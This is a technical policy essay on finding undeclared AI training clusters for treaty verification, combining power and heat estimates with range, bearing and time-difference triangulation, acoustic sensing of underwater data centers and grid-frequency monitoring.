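# Locating unreported AI training clusters by combining satellite images, power use, heat and other independent observations

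## Unreported training clusters and the signals they give off

Companies train large AI models on thousands of specialised chips, which work on a single job for weeks or months and exchange intermediate results throughout. A training cluster is a set of such chips with links fast enough to train one model together. An unreported cluster is one that its operator has not declared, whether deliberately or by oversight, to the state or organisation trying to account for such clusters.

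Large training clusters use tens to thousands of megawatts of electricity and turn nearly all of it into heat. Several proposals for international AI agreements therefore assume that outsiders could find an undeclared one. The search could be modeled on radio direction finding, in which two or more receivers at known locations each measure the direction to a transmitter, and the transmitter is where the lines cross. Whether this method works for a cluster depends on which signals leave the building and who can measure them.

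A cluster may occupy several buildings or even distant sites, so a search may have to find more than one location. *100,000 H100 Clusters* (Patel and Nishball, 2024) reports that no single data center building had room for the largest new deployments of the time, so builders spread them over a campus. Cheap optical links reach about 50 metres and more expensive ones up to about 2 kilometres. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta cluster with 83,000 chips in five buildings of about 30 megawatts each. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) considers twenty data centers, each with 5,000 chips, training one model over long-distance links. Google has already trained a Gemini model across several data centers.

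### Who would search, and why

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft of a treaty, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs above 10^24 arithmetic operations. Owners would have to declare every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents. An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, a data center chip. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, calculates H100-equivalents from peak performance. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and draw less power than a roadside fast charger for a single car.

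Even with declarations, each government has to find the clusters that people on its territory failed to declare, and other governments have to satisfy themselves that it has not hidden any of its own. Scher and colleagues think this second concern is greatest between the two great powers, where suspicion alone could make the agreement collapse. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) explains that a state that holds back while its rival carries on falls behind, so neither will hold back without a way to check on the other. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that if nobody can find hidden facilities, inspectors will monitor only the computing power that states choose to show them.

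Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory onwards than search for sites, partly because they expect a determined state to be able to hide a site with 5,000 chips. But tracking from the factory covers only chips made after it begins. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that chips already sold have to be identified some other way, so searching for sites is still useful when an agreement enters into force.

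The other group of searchers consists of rival states acting without a treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that such states will deter one another from a bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it, a situation they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. The escalation they describe starts with espionage and proceeds through covert tampering and open cyberattacks to physical strikes on data centers. An attacker needs network access for a cyberattack and coordinates for a missile strike. The paper mostly takes such knowledge for granted, and describes a hypothetical American government project in the desert as easy to observe by satellite. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) state explicitly that this kind of deterrence works only if a state can locate its rival's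 computing.

### From chips to megawatts

An H100 draws 700 watts, so 100,000 of them draw 70 megawatts. Patel and Nishball add about 575 watts per chip for the other processors, network cards and power supplies in each server, which brings the total to nearly 130 megawatts. Storage, switches and optical links add roughly a tenth more, and Patel and Nishball put the sum at about 150 megawatts. Teague and colleagues accept that figure and allow up to 200 megawatts for a cluster built from the denser hardware of the next few years.

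Neither figure includes power for cooling. Engineers express that overhead as power usage effectiveness, which SemiAnalysis, an industry research firm, defines as total facility power divided by the power used by the computing equipment. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) uses default peak values of about 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies and 1.4 for everyone else. Multiplying 150 megawatts by these values gives 180 to 210 megawatts. Patel and Nishball's estimate of yearly consumption, 1.59 terawatt-hours, is equivalent to a steady 180 megawatts, which suggests that they included cooling in that estimate. So most of the spread from 130 to 200 megawatts comes from differences in what each figure includes.

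For smaller clusters, of 100 to 10,000 H100-equivalents, Koopmanschap and Barten use a round figure of 1 kilowatt per chip. This gives the right order of magnitude but is too low by a third or more when everything on the site is included. The table below scales down the fuller figures for 100,000 chips. It probably overstates the small clusters' power use a little, since they need fewer layers of switches. The last column, from Scher and colleagues, gives the time a cluster would need to reach the limit in their draft treaty.

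| H100-equivalents | Chips alone | With servers, network and storage | With cooling as well | Time to 10^24 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 70 kW | 150 kW | 180–210 kW | 117 days |
| 1,000 | 0.7 MW | 1.5 MW | 1.8–2.1 MW | 12 days |
| 10,000 | 7 MW | 15 MW | 18–21 MW | 28 hours |
| 100,000 | 70 MW | 150 MW | 180–210 MW | under 3 hours |

By late 2026 the H100 is an old chip. Ardestani and colleagues report that Nvidia's GB200 does twice as much work per watt, so an operator using GB200s needs about half the power for the same computing capacity. Scher and Thiergart cite an improvement in energy efficiency by a factor of about 1.6 a year. An outsider who measures a site's power use therefore has to guess the generation of its chips before converting megawatts into computing capacity.

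The largest known site is far bigger than anything in the table. Epoch AI estimates from outside that SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, has 1.475 million H100-equivalents and draws 1,246 megawatts for computing equipment alone. It expects its power figures to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 per cent of the time. The older Colossus 1 was the largest when it reached 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024, and by Epoch AI's count the record has doubled every seven months since. A hidden cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents would now be about a fifteenth the size of the largest declared one, but it could still exceed the draft treaty's limit in an afternoon.

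### The heat has to go somewhere

Almost all the electricity a cluster uses becomes heat, which searchers can look for. Energy is conserved, and chips neither store it nor do mechanical work, so the current turns to heat as it meets resistance. A very small share of the energy leaves the site as light in optical fibres, radio waves or sound. The rest has to leave as heat as fast as the electricity comes in, or the equipment overheats and shuts down. A cluster drawing 100 megawatts therefore releases almost 100 megawatts of heat into its surroundings.

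The flow of air or water needed to carry that heat away follows from one formula:

V = P / (ρ × c × ΔT)

Here V is the volume per second, P the power, ρ the density of the air or water, c the energy needed to warm one kilogram of it by one degree, and ΔT the temperature rise between inlet and outlet. Air weighs about 1.2 kilograms per cubic metre and takes about 1,005 joules per kilogram per degree. With a rise of 15 degrees, each cubic metre carries away about 18,000 joules, so removing 100 megawatts takes about 5,500 cubic metres of air per second, more than the volume of two Olympic swimming pools. Water is much denser and holds more heat per kilogram. With a rise of 10 degrees, each cubic metre carries away about 42 million joules, so about 2.4 cubic metres per second is enough for the same 100 megawatts.

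Evaporation needs even less water. Evaporating a kilogram of water absorbs about 2.4 million joules, so a site that removed all 100 megawatts of heat this way would lose about 40 kilograms of water a second, or about 3,600 tonnes a day.

Real sites combine these routes. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, liquid usually runs through metal plates on the chips and passes its heat to a water circuit, which carries it out of the computer rooms. Outside, either a cooling tower evaporates water or fans blow air over the coils of a chiller, which is in effect a large refrigerator. A single rack of recent chips can draw more than 100 kilowatts, against about 10 in an ordinary data center, so the bulky part of the cooling plant normally stands in the open. An operator can change the cooling medium, or move less of it at a higher temperature, but the site still gives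 off the same amount of heat. The heat falls only if the operator runs fewer chips, slower chips or more efficient ones, and large sites average 60 to 80 per cent of their capacity in practice, according to Epoch AI.

### The channels

Besides giving off heat, a cluster leaves traces through its buildings, its power supply, the sale of its chips and the people who know about it. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) sorts ten ways of checking by whose consent they require. A state can use some of them from outside without asking anyone, and arms controllers call these national technical means. Others need access from the suspected state, or rules that bind chip makers. The table uses the same principle and adds channels from Koopmanschap and Barten, from Scher and Thiergart, and from Teague and colleagues.

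| Channel | What it picks up | From where | Whose cooperation it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible images | Buildings, cooling plant, substations, construction | Satellites, aircraft | None for satellites; permission to overfly for aircraft |
| Thermal images | Warm equipment, exhaust air or water | Satellites, aircraft | As for visible images |
| Radar images | Construction, ships, large structures | Satellites | None |
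| Electricity records | Size and steadiness of the load | Utility meters, grid sensors | The utility or host state, unless spies obtain the data |
| Sound and vibration | Fans, pumps, compressors | Microphones, seismometers or underwater hydrophones | Usually whoever controls the land or water nearby |
| Radio emissions | Stray signals from electrical equipment | Antennas near the site | Usually whoever controls the land nearby |
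| Network traffic | Data entering and leaving the site | Cables and exchanges | Network operators, unless spies intercept it |
| Trade and financial records | Chip sales, shipments, large payments | Company books, customs offices, banks | The firms and governments that hold them |
| Permits and company documents | Planned buildings and power supply | Public archives, regulators | None where the documents are public |
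| Insiders | Existence, place and purpose of a project | Staff, contractors, local residents | The individuals; official interviews also need the host state |
| Inspections | Chips and, with enough access, their use | Inside the site | Host state and operator |
| Signals from the chips | Response times to distant servers, activity logs | Servers elsewhere | Chip makers and usually the operator |

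A domestic regulator with legal powers can observe nearly every signal in the table, while a foreign rival starts with satellites, public documents and whatever its intelligence service can steal.

### Four tasks inside "finding"

Detecting a cluster means learning that it exists, which can happen without learning where it is. For example, an engineer might tell a foreign embassy about a secret project, or an auditor might be unable to account for 20,000 chips.

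Locating an unreported cluster means giving its position with a stated margin of error. A site can be located before anyone suspects it is a cluster. For example, a warm patch in a satellite image has coordinates from the start, and may turn out to be a steelworks.

Someone then has to recognise the site as a data center. Aluminium smelters use comparable amounts of power, and Scher and colleagues imagine inspectors visiting every one to check that nobody has converted it. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government count of 137 cryptocurrency mines in the country, some as large as 500 megawatts. These mines are also full of computers, but not the kind used to train AI. Ordinary data centers can be mistaken for AI clusters too. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart cited an estimate that more than 80 per cent of data center power went to work other than AI.

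Establishing that the site trains AI is even harder. Ardestani and colleagues note that Meta's 150-megawatt cluster can use the same chips in the same buildings either to train models or to run finished ones for users. Epoch AI acknowledges that outsiders often do not know for sure who is using the computing inside a finished data center, and an operator can divide one site among many customers and jobs.

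How much it matters what a cluster is used for depends on who is searching. Wasil and colleagues treat an unauthorised data center and an unauthorised training run as separate violations. Under the draft treaty, an undeclared cluster above the size limit is a breach whatever it computes, so a treaty party can stop once it has shown that the chips are there. A state weighing sabotage has to go further, because Hendrycks and colleagues want it to distinguish a destabilising project from a data center that merely serves consumers. They expect it to use the threat of attack to obtain inspections, so that it need not rely on espionage alone. Crossing ranges or bearings from known stations could only help locate the source of a signal that someone has already identified as worth following.

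## How ranges and bearings from known stations fix a point

A single measurement of range or bearing places a source somewhere on a curve. A second station at a different location gives a second curve, and the source lies where the two cross. Over a few tens of kilometres, the ground can be treated as a flat plane, so school geometry is enough to describe the three common methods. Ranges and time differences need one more station if the source's height is also unknown, but maps normally give the height of the ground where a data center stands.

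### Ranges: crossing circles

A source at distance d₁ from a station lies on a circle of radius d₁ around it. If the station is at (x₁, y₁) and the source at (x, y), then

(x − x₁)² + (y − y₁)² = d₁²

Two circles usually cross at two points. To find them, put station A at (0, 0) and station B at (L, 0), and subtract one circle's equation from the other's. The squares of x and y cancel, which leaves

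x = (d₁² − d₂² + L²) / (2L) and y = ±√(d₁² − x²)

Ranges from two stations leave two possible points, which are mirror images across the line through the stations. A range from a third station that is not on that line shows which point is correct. Sometimes a map is enough, for example when one of the points is in a lake.

Suppose stations A, B and C are at (0, 0), (10, 0) and (0, 10), in kilometres, and the source is at (3, 4). Its ranges are 5.00 km from A, 8.06 km from B and 6.71 km from C. The circles around A and B cross at (3, 4) and (3, −4). The second point is 14.3 km from C, so C's range rules it out.

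Cheng, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Constrained Geometric Configuration Optimization for Source Localization Systems*, describe two ways to measure a range. A station can send out a pulse, time the echo and halve the round trip. Or it can work out the distance from how faint the signal has become:

S = P₀ − 10 γ log₁₀ d

Here S is the received strength in decibels, P₀ the strength of the source and γ the rate at which the signal fades with distance. Cheng and colleagues assume that P₀ and γ are known from calibration or earlier knowledge. Searchers cannot calibrate a source they have not found, so they would have to guess. If γ is 2, overestimating P₀ by 6 decibels doubles the estimated range. Comparing the strengths at two stations removes P₀ and gives the ratio of their distances from the source. This ratio also defines a circle, but the circle is not centred on either station.

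### Time differences: crossing hyperbolas

An uncooperative source does not announce when it sent a signal, so a listening station cannot convert an arrival time into a range. If the signal leaves at an unknown time t₀ and travels at speed c, it reaches station A at t₀ + d₁/c and station B at t₀ + d₂/c. Subtracting one time from the other removes t₀:

d₂ − d₁ = c (t₂ − t₁)

The points that are, for example, 3 km closer to A than to B form one branch of a hyperbola, a curve that bends around A. Far from the stations, this curve is almost a straight line, so a time difference from two stations close together works much like a bearing.

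Three stations give three differences in arrival time, but only two are independent, because the third can be calculated from the other two. In the example above, a sound travelling at 340 metres per second reaches B about 9.0 seconds after A, and C about 5.0 seconds after A. The two hyperbolas cross only at (3, 4).

Compagnoni, Notari and colleagues (2014), in *A comprehensive analysis of the geometry of TDOA maps in localisation problems*, reduce the three-station case to a quadratic equation, which has two acceptable solutions for some source positions. A source behind station A, at (−3, −3), produces exactly the same two time differences as one at (0.38, 0.38), nearly 5 km away. *Source localization and denoising* (2015) maps the three regions where this happens and concludes that the measurements alone cannot separate the two positions there. Adding a fourth station normally resolves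 the ambiguity.

The stations' clocks also have to agree. A one-millisecond clock error changes the calculated distance difference by 34 centimetres for sound and 300 kilometres for radio waves.

### Bearings: crossing lines

A bearing is the simplest case, because the curve is a straight line. If a station at (x₁, y₁) measures the direction to the source as an angle a₁ from the x-axis, then

x sin a₁ − y cos a₁ = x₁ sin a₁ − y₁ cos a₁

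A second station gives a second equation of the same kind, with angle a₂. Calling the right-hand sides k₁ and k₂, the solution is

x = (k₂ cos a₁ − k₁ cos a₂) / sin(a₂ − a₁)

y = (k₂ sin a₁ − k₁ sin a₂) / sin(a₂ − a₁)

Two stations are therefore enough, provided that the source is not in line with both, a condition also stated in *A Statistically Modelling Method for Performance Limits in Sensor Localization* (2011). Otherwise, the two lines coincide, the sine in the denominator is zero and the source could be anywhere along the line.

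The same error in bearing causes a larger error in position the farther the source is from the station. *Theoretical Guarantees for AOA-based Localization* (2025) shows that if the bearing is wrong by an angle e, the source lies r sin e to one side of the measured line, where r is its range from the station. An error of 2 degrees puts the line 350 metres off at 10 km and 3.5 km off at 100 km.

*Time-Efficient Active Bearing-Only Localization with Reception and Coverage Guarantees* (2026) treats each bearing as a wedge instead of a line, with its tip at the station and its sides set by the largest possible error in either direction. The source lies inside the polygon where several wedges overlap. If each bearing may be wrong by up to 2 degrees either way, two bearings that differ by less than 4 degrees leave a region that extends indefinitely.

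| Measurement | Curve | Stations needed on flat ground | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range from an echo | Circle | 2 for a pair of candidate points, 3 for one point | A pulse strong enough to return, and accurate timing |
| Range from signal strength | Circle | 2 for a pair of candidate points, 3 for one point | The source's power and the rate of fading |
| Time difference of arrival | One branch of a hyperbola | 3, or 4 where two positions fit | Synchronised clocks |
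| Bearing | Straight line | 2, not in line with the source | An array of antennas or microphones that resolves small angles |

### Least squares for noisy measurements

With more stations than the minimum, errors in the measurements keep the curves from all passing through one point. Three bearings, for example, usually form a small triangle, which navigators call a cocked hat. The usual remedy is least squares, which selects the position that disagrees least with all the measurements together. It minimises

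Q(x, y) = Σ (mᵢ − fᵢ(x, y))² / σᵢ²

where mᵢ is the measurement at station i, fᵢ(x, y) the value that a source at (x, y) would produce there without error, and σᵢ the typical size of that station's error. Halving a station's error gives it four times the weight.

*Statistical Theory of Passive Location Systems* (Torrieri, 1983), a US Army report, describes a procedure for estimating the position. The procedure starts from a rough guess and replaces each curve near the guess with a straight line, which makes the equations linear and easy to solve. The solution becomes the next guess, and a few rounds are usually enough. The same calculation gives an expected error for the result. If the measurement errors follow a bell curve, the result is also the position that makes the measurements most probable, to the extent that the straight lines approximate the curves well.

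Suppose the stations in the earlier example measure 5.20, 8.00 and 6.60 km, with errors of +200, −60 and −110 metres. The pairs of circles now cross at (3.15, 4.14), (3.10, 4.17) and (3.21, 4.23). The least-squares estimate is (3.14, 4.16), about 210 metres from the true source.

The three crossings are within 130 metres of one another, so anyone judging the fix by how well the circles agree would be too confident. *Statistical theory of d.f. fixing* (Stansfield, 1947), an early paper on radio direction finding, shows that, subject to some qualifications, the reliability of a fix depends on the accuracy of the instruments and the layout of the stations, not on the size of its particular cocked hat (the triangle formed by the crossings). *Navigational Errors*, a chapter in Bowditch's handbook for American navigators, gives the same warning and adds that repeating a measurement averages out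 random errors but does not reduce a constant error.

When least squares is applied to bearings, the measured angle appears on both sides of the straight-line equation, so its errors do not simply average out. *Multi-Target Localization Using Polarization Sensitive Arrays* (2021) describes linear least squares methods for bearings as inherently biased. *Theoretical Guarantees for AOA-based Localization* derives a corrected least squares method whose error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of measurements.

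### Dilution of precision

The same instruments can give a good fix or a poor one depending on where they stand. Dilution of precision is the factor by which the layout multiplies measurement error into position error. For ranges with equal, independent errors, *Accuracy of Range-Based Cooperative Localization in Wireless Sensor Networks* (2013) calculates it from the matrix

H = (GᵀG)⁻¹

where each row of G describes how one range changes as the source moves a little east or north. The square root of the sum of H's diagonal entries is the multiplying factor. For a source at (3, 4) and stations A, B and C, the factor is 1.2, so ranges good to 100 metres give a position good to about 120 metres. For a source at (60, 80), 100 km from A, the factor is 9.4. The ranges are just as accurate, but the three stations now see the source from almost the same direction, and their circles cross at shallow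 angles.

With two bearings the formula is short enough to derive in full. Let the lines cross at an angle g, and let bearing errors shift them sideways by e₁ and e₂ near the source. Trigonometry gives the distance D by which the crossing moves:

D² = (e₁² + e₂² − 2 e₁ e₂ cos g) / sin² g

If the two errors are independent and average zero, the product e₁e₂ also averages zero, and the last term disappears. An angular error of s radians shifts a line by about s times the range, so the root-mean-square position error is

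s √(r₁² + r₂²) / sin g

Two degrees is 0.0349 radians. At 10 km from both stations, the error is 0.0349 × 14.1 = 0.49 km if the lines cross at 90 degrees. If they cross at 10 degrees, the sine is 0.174 and the error is 2.8 km. The table covers the angles in between and gives the distance between stations that produces each one. Its last two columns use formulas from *Navigational Errors* to split the error into a part along the general direction of the sight lines and a part across it.

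| Crossing angle | Distance between stations | Root-mean-square error | Error along the sight lines | Error across them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90° | 14.1 km | 0.49 km | 0.35 km | 0.35 km |
| 60° | 10.0 km | 0.57 km | 0.49 km | 0.29 km |
| 30° | 5.2 km | 0.99 km | 0.95 km | 0.26 km |
| 20° | 3.5 km | 1.44 km | 1.42 km | 0.25 km |
| 10° | 1.7 km | 2.84 km | 2.83 km | 0.25 km |

Nearly all the extra error at small crossing angles is therefore in distance from the stations. If the errors follow a bell curve, there is a 95 per cent probability that the source lies within an ellipse of about 2.3 square kilometres when the lines cross at 90 degrees. At 10 degrees, the ellipse is long and thin and covers about 13 square kilometres.

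*Trajectory Optimization in Single and Dual-UAV Bearing-Only Target Localization* (Xiao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives a matching result for two drones with cameras. In three dimensions, the squared error contains the same 2/sin² g term, plus a constant for the remaining direction. The error is smallest when the bearings cross at 90 degrees and grows without limit as the angle approaches zero. In simulations with two drones, a flight planner that rewarded wide crossing angles and included other changes reduced the error by about 70 per cent compared with a conventional planner.

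Drones can move to a better angle, but a foreign state looking for a cluster may have to keep its ground stations outside the border. Cheng and colleagues study this kind of restriction, where every sensor must stay beyond a minimum distance from the source and within a limited sector as seen from it. If two stations are 100 km apart on a border and the site is 300 km inland, opposite the midpoint between them, the bearings cross at 19 degrees. An error of 2 degrees in each bearing then gives a position error of about 46 km. Better instruments, with bearing errors of 0.1 degrees, would reduce this to 2.3 km, and moving the stations further apart would also help.

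Time differences also locate a source poorly in some places. Compagnoni and colleagues show that with three stations, the method breaks down on the line through any two of them, outside the segment that joins them. Moving a source along either outer part of the line doesn't change the difference in its distances to the two stations.

### False crossings

If several sources give off similar signals, a station measures several bearings, but these don't show which source each belongs to. If two stations detect the same k sources, each of the k lines from one station can cross each of the k lines from the other. This makes up to k² crossings, of which only k are real. Engineers call the false crossings ghosts. Three sources can produce up to six ghosts, and ten can produce up to ninety.

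For example, suppose stations at (0, 0) and (10, 0) each measure bearings to sources at (2, 4) and (8, 4). The four bearing lines cross at the sources, but also at (5, 10) and (5, 2.5), where there is no source. More accurate instruments at the same two stations would not remove these false crossings, because each one fits a bearing from each station perfectly.

A third station at (0, 10) can rule out the ghosts at (5, 10) and (5, 2.5). Seen from there, the first is more than 35 degrees from either real source and the second is at least 15 degrees from either, so bearings accurate to 2 degrees are enough. *Ghost Target Elimination in 5G Reference Signals ISAC via Multi-static Multilateration* (2026) uses the same kind of check on false ranges caused by the repeating pattern of mobile phone signals. These look exactly like real targets at any single receiver, but they do not agree across several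 receivers. The method reliably separates real from false for one target, except in edge cases. With several targets, it is still difficult to decide which measurements belong together.

The check becomes less effective as the number of sources grows. Suppose a third station sees ten similar sources spread across a 90-degree sector, and analysts keep any crossing within 4 degrees of one of its bearings, which is twice the typical error. Each bearing then covers 8 of the 90 degrees. A false crossing in a random direction within the sector misses all ten bearings with a probability of (1 − 8/90)¹⁰, or about 39 per cent, so analysts would keep about 55 of the 90 false crossings. With bearings ten times as accurate and a tolerance of 0.4 degrees, they would keep only about eight.

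Analysts can remove more ghosts by requiring every measurement to belong to exactly one source, but the number of ways to match them grows very quickly. *Device-Free Sensing in OFDM Cellular Network* (2021) counts (k!)² possible matchings for k targets and three stations, which is 36 for three targets and about 13 trillion for ten. A good algorithm need not try them all, but even a complete search may leave more than one possible answer. *Networked Sensing in 6G Cellular Networks* (2022) describes one layout where a wrong matching fits all the measurements and produces two false targets, and another where only the correct matching fits.

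Searchers can tell sources apart when each carries a label, such as a radio transmitter's own frequency. *Passive Multi-Target Tracking Using the Adaptive Birth Intensity PHD Filter* (2019) describes locating a single source as well understood, and locating several on one frequency as significantly more complex. An unreported cluster surrounded by other industrial sites is closer to the second case if its fans and transformers resemble theirs.

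### The argument for locating a cluster this way

The claim that searchers could find an unreported cluster by crossing observations depends on six premises:

1. Every large cluster emits signals that its operator cannot remove.
2. Each observation of those signals constrains the cluster's position as a range or a bearing does.
3. The errors in the observations are independent.
4. The searchers know the positions of their stations.
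5. The signals reach the stations along clear paths.
6. There is only one source.

Therefore the constraints meet at the site.

If all six premises are true and there are enough stations, the conclusion follows, except that the constraints meet in an area rather than at a point. The size of that area depends on the errors and on the angles at which the constraints cross. Someone would still have to show that the source in that area was a training cluster.

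The last four premises are common assumptions in this field. Compagnoni and colleagues assume synchronised receivers at known positions, a single source and a uniform medium with hardly any echoes. *Navigational Errors* assumes that errors are independent and that navigators have already removed any constant ones. People who locate radio beacons can often meet all these conditions, and the network that monitors nuclear tests has fixed stations at published positions. But people searching for a hidden data center may have to use whatever sensors and records they can get.

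Extra observations add less than they appear to when their errors are not independent. Averaging four measurements of the same range halves the error if they are independent, but leaves it unchanged if they are copies of one measurement. For two bearings, the error formula must then include the term that drops out when errors are independent. At a crossing angle of 10 degrees and a range of 10 km, 2-degree errors in both bearings move the fix by only 0.35 km if they are in the same direction, but by 4 km if they are in opposite directions.

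An error in a station's assumed position affects the fix much as a measurement error does, and Torrieri includes it in the calculation that way. If a station is 500 metres from its assumed position, its circle is centred 500 metres from the right place. A blocked or reflected signal can make a range too long, or make a bearing point towards a hillside instead of the source. With more than one source, circles or bearing lines from different sources can also cross where there is no source.

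The first two premises are about data centers. Conservation of energy supports the first premise for heat, because nearly all the power a running cluster draws must leave it as heat. It does not support the premise for sound or radio emissions, which an operator may be able to reduce. Even a signal that nobody can remove may still be too faint to measure from a distance.

The second premise matters most because the geometry applies only to measurements that trace a curve on the map. A country's total electricity consumption may be consistent with a hidden 100-megawatt cluster, but it doesn't define a circle, hyperbola or line along which to search.

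## Data center signals that do yield a range or a bearing

Some signals from a data center can narrow the location of their source to a curve or an area on the map. Microphones can measure the direction of a sound, grid sensors can time the arrival of an electrical disturbance, exhaust can be traced upwind, and a chip's response time sets a maximum distance between it and a server. These methods work over very different distances, and some may locate a transformer or a power station instead of the cluster itself.

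### Sound under water

Triangulation is simplest for a cluster on the seabed. Highlander, a Chinese company, already runs small commercial data centers in sealed, seawater-cooled pods about 35 metres down off Hainan. Teague and colleagues asked whether a state could hide 100,000 H100-equivalents this way. They assume 75 to 100 pods of 2 megawatts each, covering 1.7 to 9 hectares. The waste heat would mostly disperse before reaching the surface, but the transformers would emit a hum that could be triangulated.

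A transformer hums because the alternating current magnetizes its steel core twice in each cycle, and the core stretches and shrinks slightly each time. This produces a steady tone at twice the frequency of the supply, so 100 hertz in most countries and 120 hertz in North America, with overtones at multiples of those frequencies.

Teague and colleagues estimate the loudness by scaling up from single transformers. Published tables list a transformer of the right size at 60 to 61 decibels in air, on a scale that discounts low tones as human hearing does. Correcting for that adds 12 to 19 decibels, and converting from air to water adds about 61 more. The pod's hull blocks 15 to 25 decibels, and combining the sound of 75 to 100 pods adds 19 to 20. The total is 127 to 147 decibels relative to one micropascal at one metre, the usual underwater scale. The same intensity in air would measure about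 66 to 86 decibels, roughly between conversation and heavy traffic. Teague and colleagues call the total an order-of-magnitude estimate, with a margin of 15 decibels either way.

Over moderate distances in shallow water, sound weakens by about 15 log₁₀ r decibels after r metres. Teague and colleagues take 75 decibels as the faintest tone that a sensor could pick out from shipping noise, so the hum remains detectable out to

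r = 10^((S − 75) / 15)

where S is the source level. This gives about 3 km for 127 decibels and about 60 km for 147. They consider 5 to 20 km more defensible, because the seabed absorbs more of the sound over long distances in such shallow water. Even that range is rough, since in this formula an error of 15 decibels changes the distance by a factor of ten.

The US Navy's SOSUS network of underwater microphones can detect less than a watt of sound from several hundred kilometres away. But it relies on a layer of the deep ocean, roughly 600 to 1,200 metres down, that carries sound unusually far, so it would be of little use against data center pods in shallow coastal water. Searchers there would need sensors nearby, such as the AN/SSQ-53 DIFAR sonobuoy, a floating sensor that measures the direction of a sound and reports by radio for up to eight hours. With two of these buoys, searchers can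 locate the source where the bearings cross.

Suppose both buoys are 10 km from the cluster, their bearings cross at a right angle, and each bearing is typically wrong by 5 degrees. The root-mean-square position error is 1.2 km, and the ellipse with a 95 per cent chance of containing the source covers about 14 square kilometres, at least 150 times the area of the cluster. An underwater drone could still survey that area with sonar.

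Getting the buoys into position may be harder than measuring the bearings. A state's territorial sea extends 22 km from its coast. Buoys that can detect the cluster from 20 km away can stay outside that limit if the cluster is more than 2 km offshore. If their range is only 5 km, the cluster has to be more than 17 km offshore. Teague and colleagues expect searchers would usually have to place sensors inside the limit, using a submarine, a ship under civilian cover or an aircraft. A state hiding a cluster would plausibly watch for all three.

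Even a good fix on the hum would not identify a data center, because ships' generators, offshore platforms, wind farms and pumping stations also use alternating current and produce sound in the same narrow band. A single offshore wind turbine has a source level of about 156 decibels, 9 to 29 decibels above the estimate for the whole cluster. Two buoys off a busy coast would therefore record many bearings at 100 hertz, and most of the points where those bearings cross would be false locations.

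Searchers could rule out ships because ships move. They could also compare overtones and check each remaining position against a list of declared installations. These steps would still not distinguish an undeclared data center from an undeclared pumping station. Teague and colleagues conclude that confirmation would probably require a drone with active sonar, whose pulses and engine noise an alert host could detect.

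### Disturbances on the grid

Most clusters on land draw power from a public grid, which can carry a disturbance much further than water carries a hum. All the generators on a connected grid turn in step. When a large power station fails, the remaining generators make up the missing power from their own rotational energy and slow down. Those closest to the failure slow first, and the drop in frequency spreads across the network as a wave. When a large load disconnects, the generators briefly speed up instead.

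Engineers already locate such events with FNET/GridEye, a network of frequency sensors. *Measurement-Based Assessment of Decadal Inertia and Primary Frequency Response Trends* (2026) uses its records from across North America to study sudden losses of generation. According to *Frequency Observations and Statistic Analysis of Worldwide Main Power Grids Using FNET/GridEye* (2019), each sensor takes ten measurements a second and marks them with GPS time. The sensors connect to local distribution networks, not to high-voltage transmission lines, so a foreign state could in principle run one from any building with mains power, without access to a utility's meters.

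Each difference in arrival time between two sensors places the event on a hyperbola, and the calculation finds where the hyperbolas cross. *Time Stamp Attack on Wide Area Monitoring System in Smart Grid* (2011) describes software that compares the frequency at each sensor with its level before the event and records when the two diverge. The software then uses these arrival times and the speed of the wave to calculate where and when the event happened. *Calculate Center-of-Inertia Frequency and System RoCoF Using PMU Data* (2020) reproduces one of the network's event reports, which includes the event's estimated location and size.

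The main weakness is the assumed speed. *A Simulation-based Education Approach for the Electromagnetic and Electromechanical Transient Waves* (2020) simulates the loss of a generator in a model of the north-eastern North American grid, and estimates its position from arrival times at three points. The estimate misses the true location because the wave travels faster in some directions than in others. The interval between measurements also limits precision. A wave traveling at 500 km a second, for example, covers 50 km in the tenth of a second between two measurements, although software can interpolate. Errors of this size may not matter to an engineer working out which power station on a list has failed, but they matter much more in a search for a building that isn't on any list.

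A cluster running at constant power would cause no wave at all. Training, however, makes the load change suddenly in two ways.

Large training runs often crash. Teague and colleagues cite Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, which was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. The load also swings during normal operation, because the chips compute almost in lockstep, pause to exchange results and then compute again. *EasyRider* (2026) reports that an H100's power falls by 80 per cent almost instantly at each pause. If all the chips paused at once, the load would fall by about 9 megawatts for Meta's cluster and 56 megawatts for a cluster of 100,000 H100s. The failure of a large power station can remove 1,000 megawatts or more, so even the larger cluster would make a much smaller wave than the events that engineers most want to locate. Searchers could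 use repeated crashes at one site to average out random errors, but not an error in the assumed speed of the wave.

The regular swings might be easier to detect, because analysts can add up many cycles of a faint oscillation. *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025) models the power use of a training site as a signal that fluctuates around one main frequency. According to the paper, grid monitoring reports have linked AI data centers to oscillations near 1 hertz. Such an oscillation would also be some evidence that the site trains models, which neither a hum nor a plume can provide. It would not be conclusive, since a badly adjusted controller at a power station can also make a grid oscillate.

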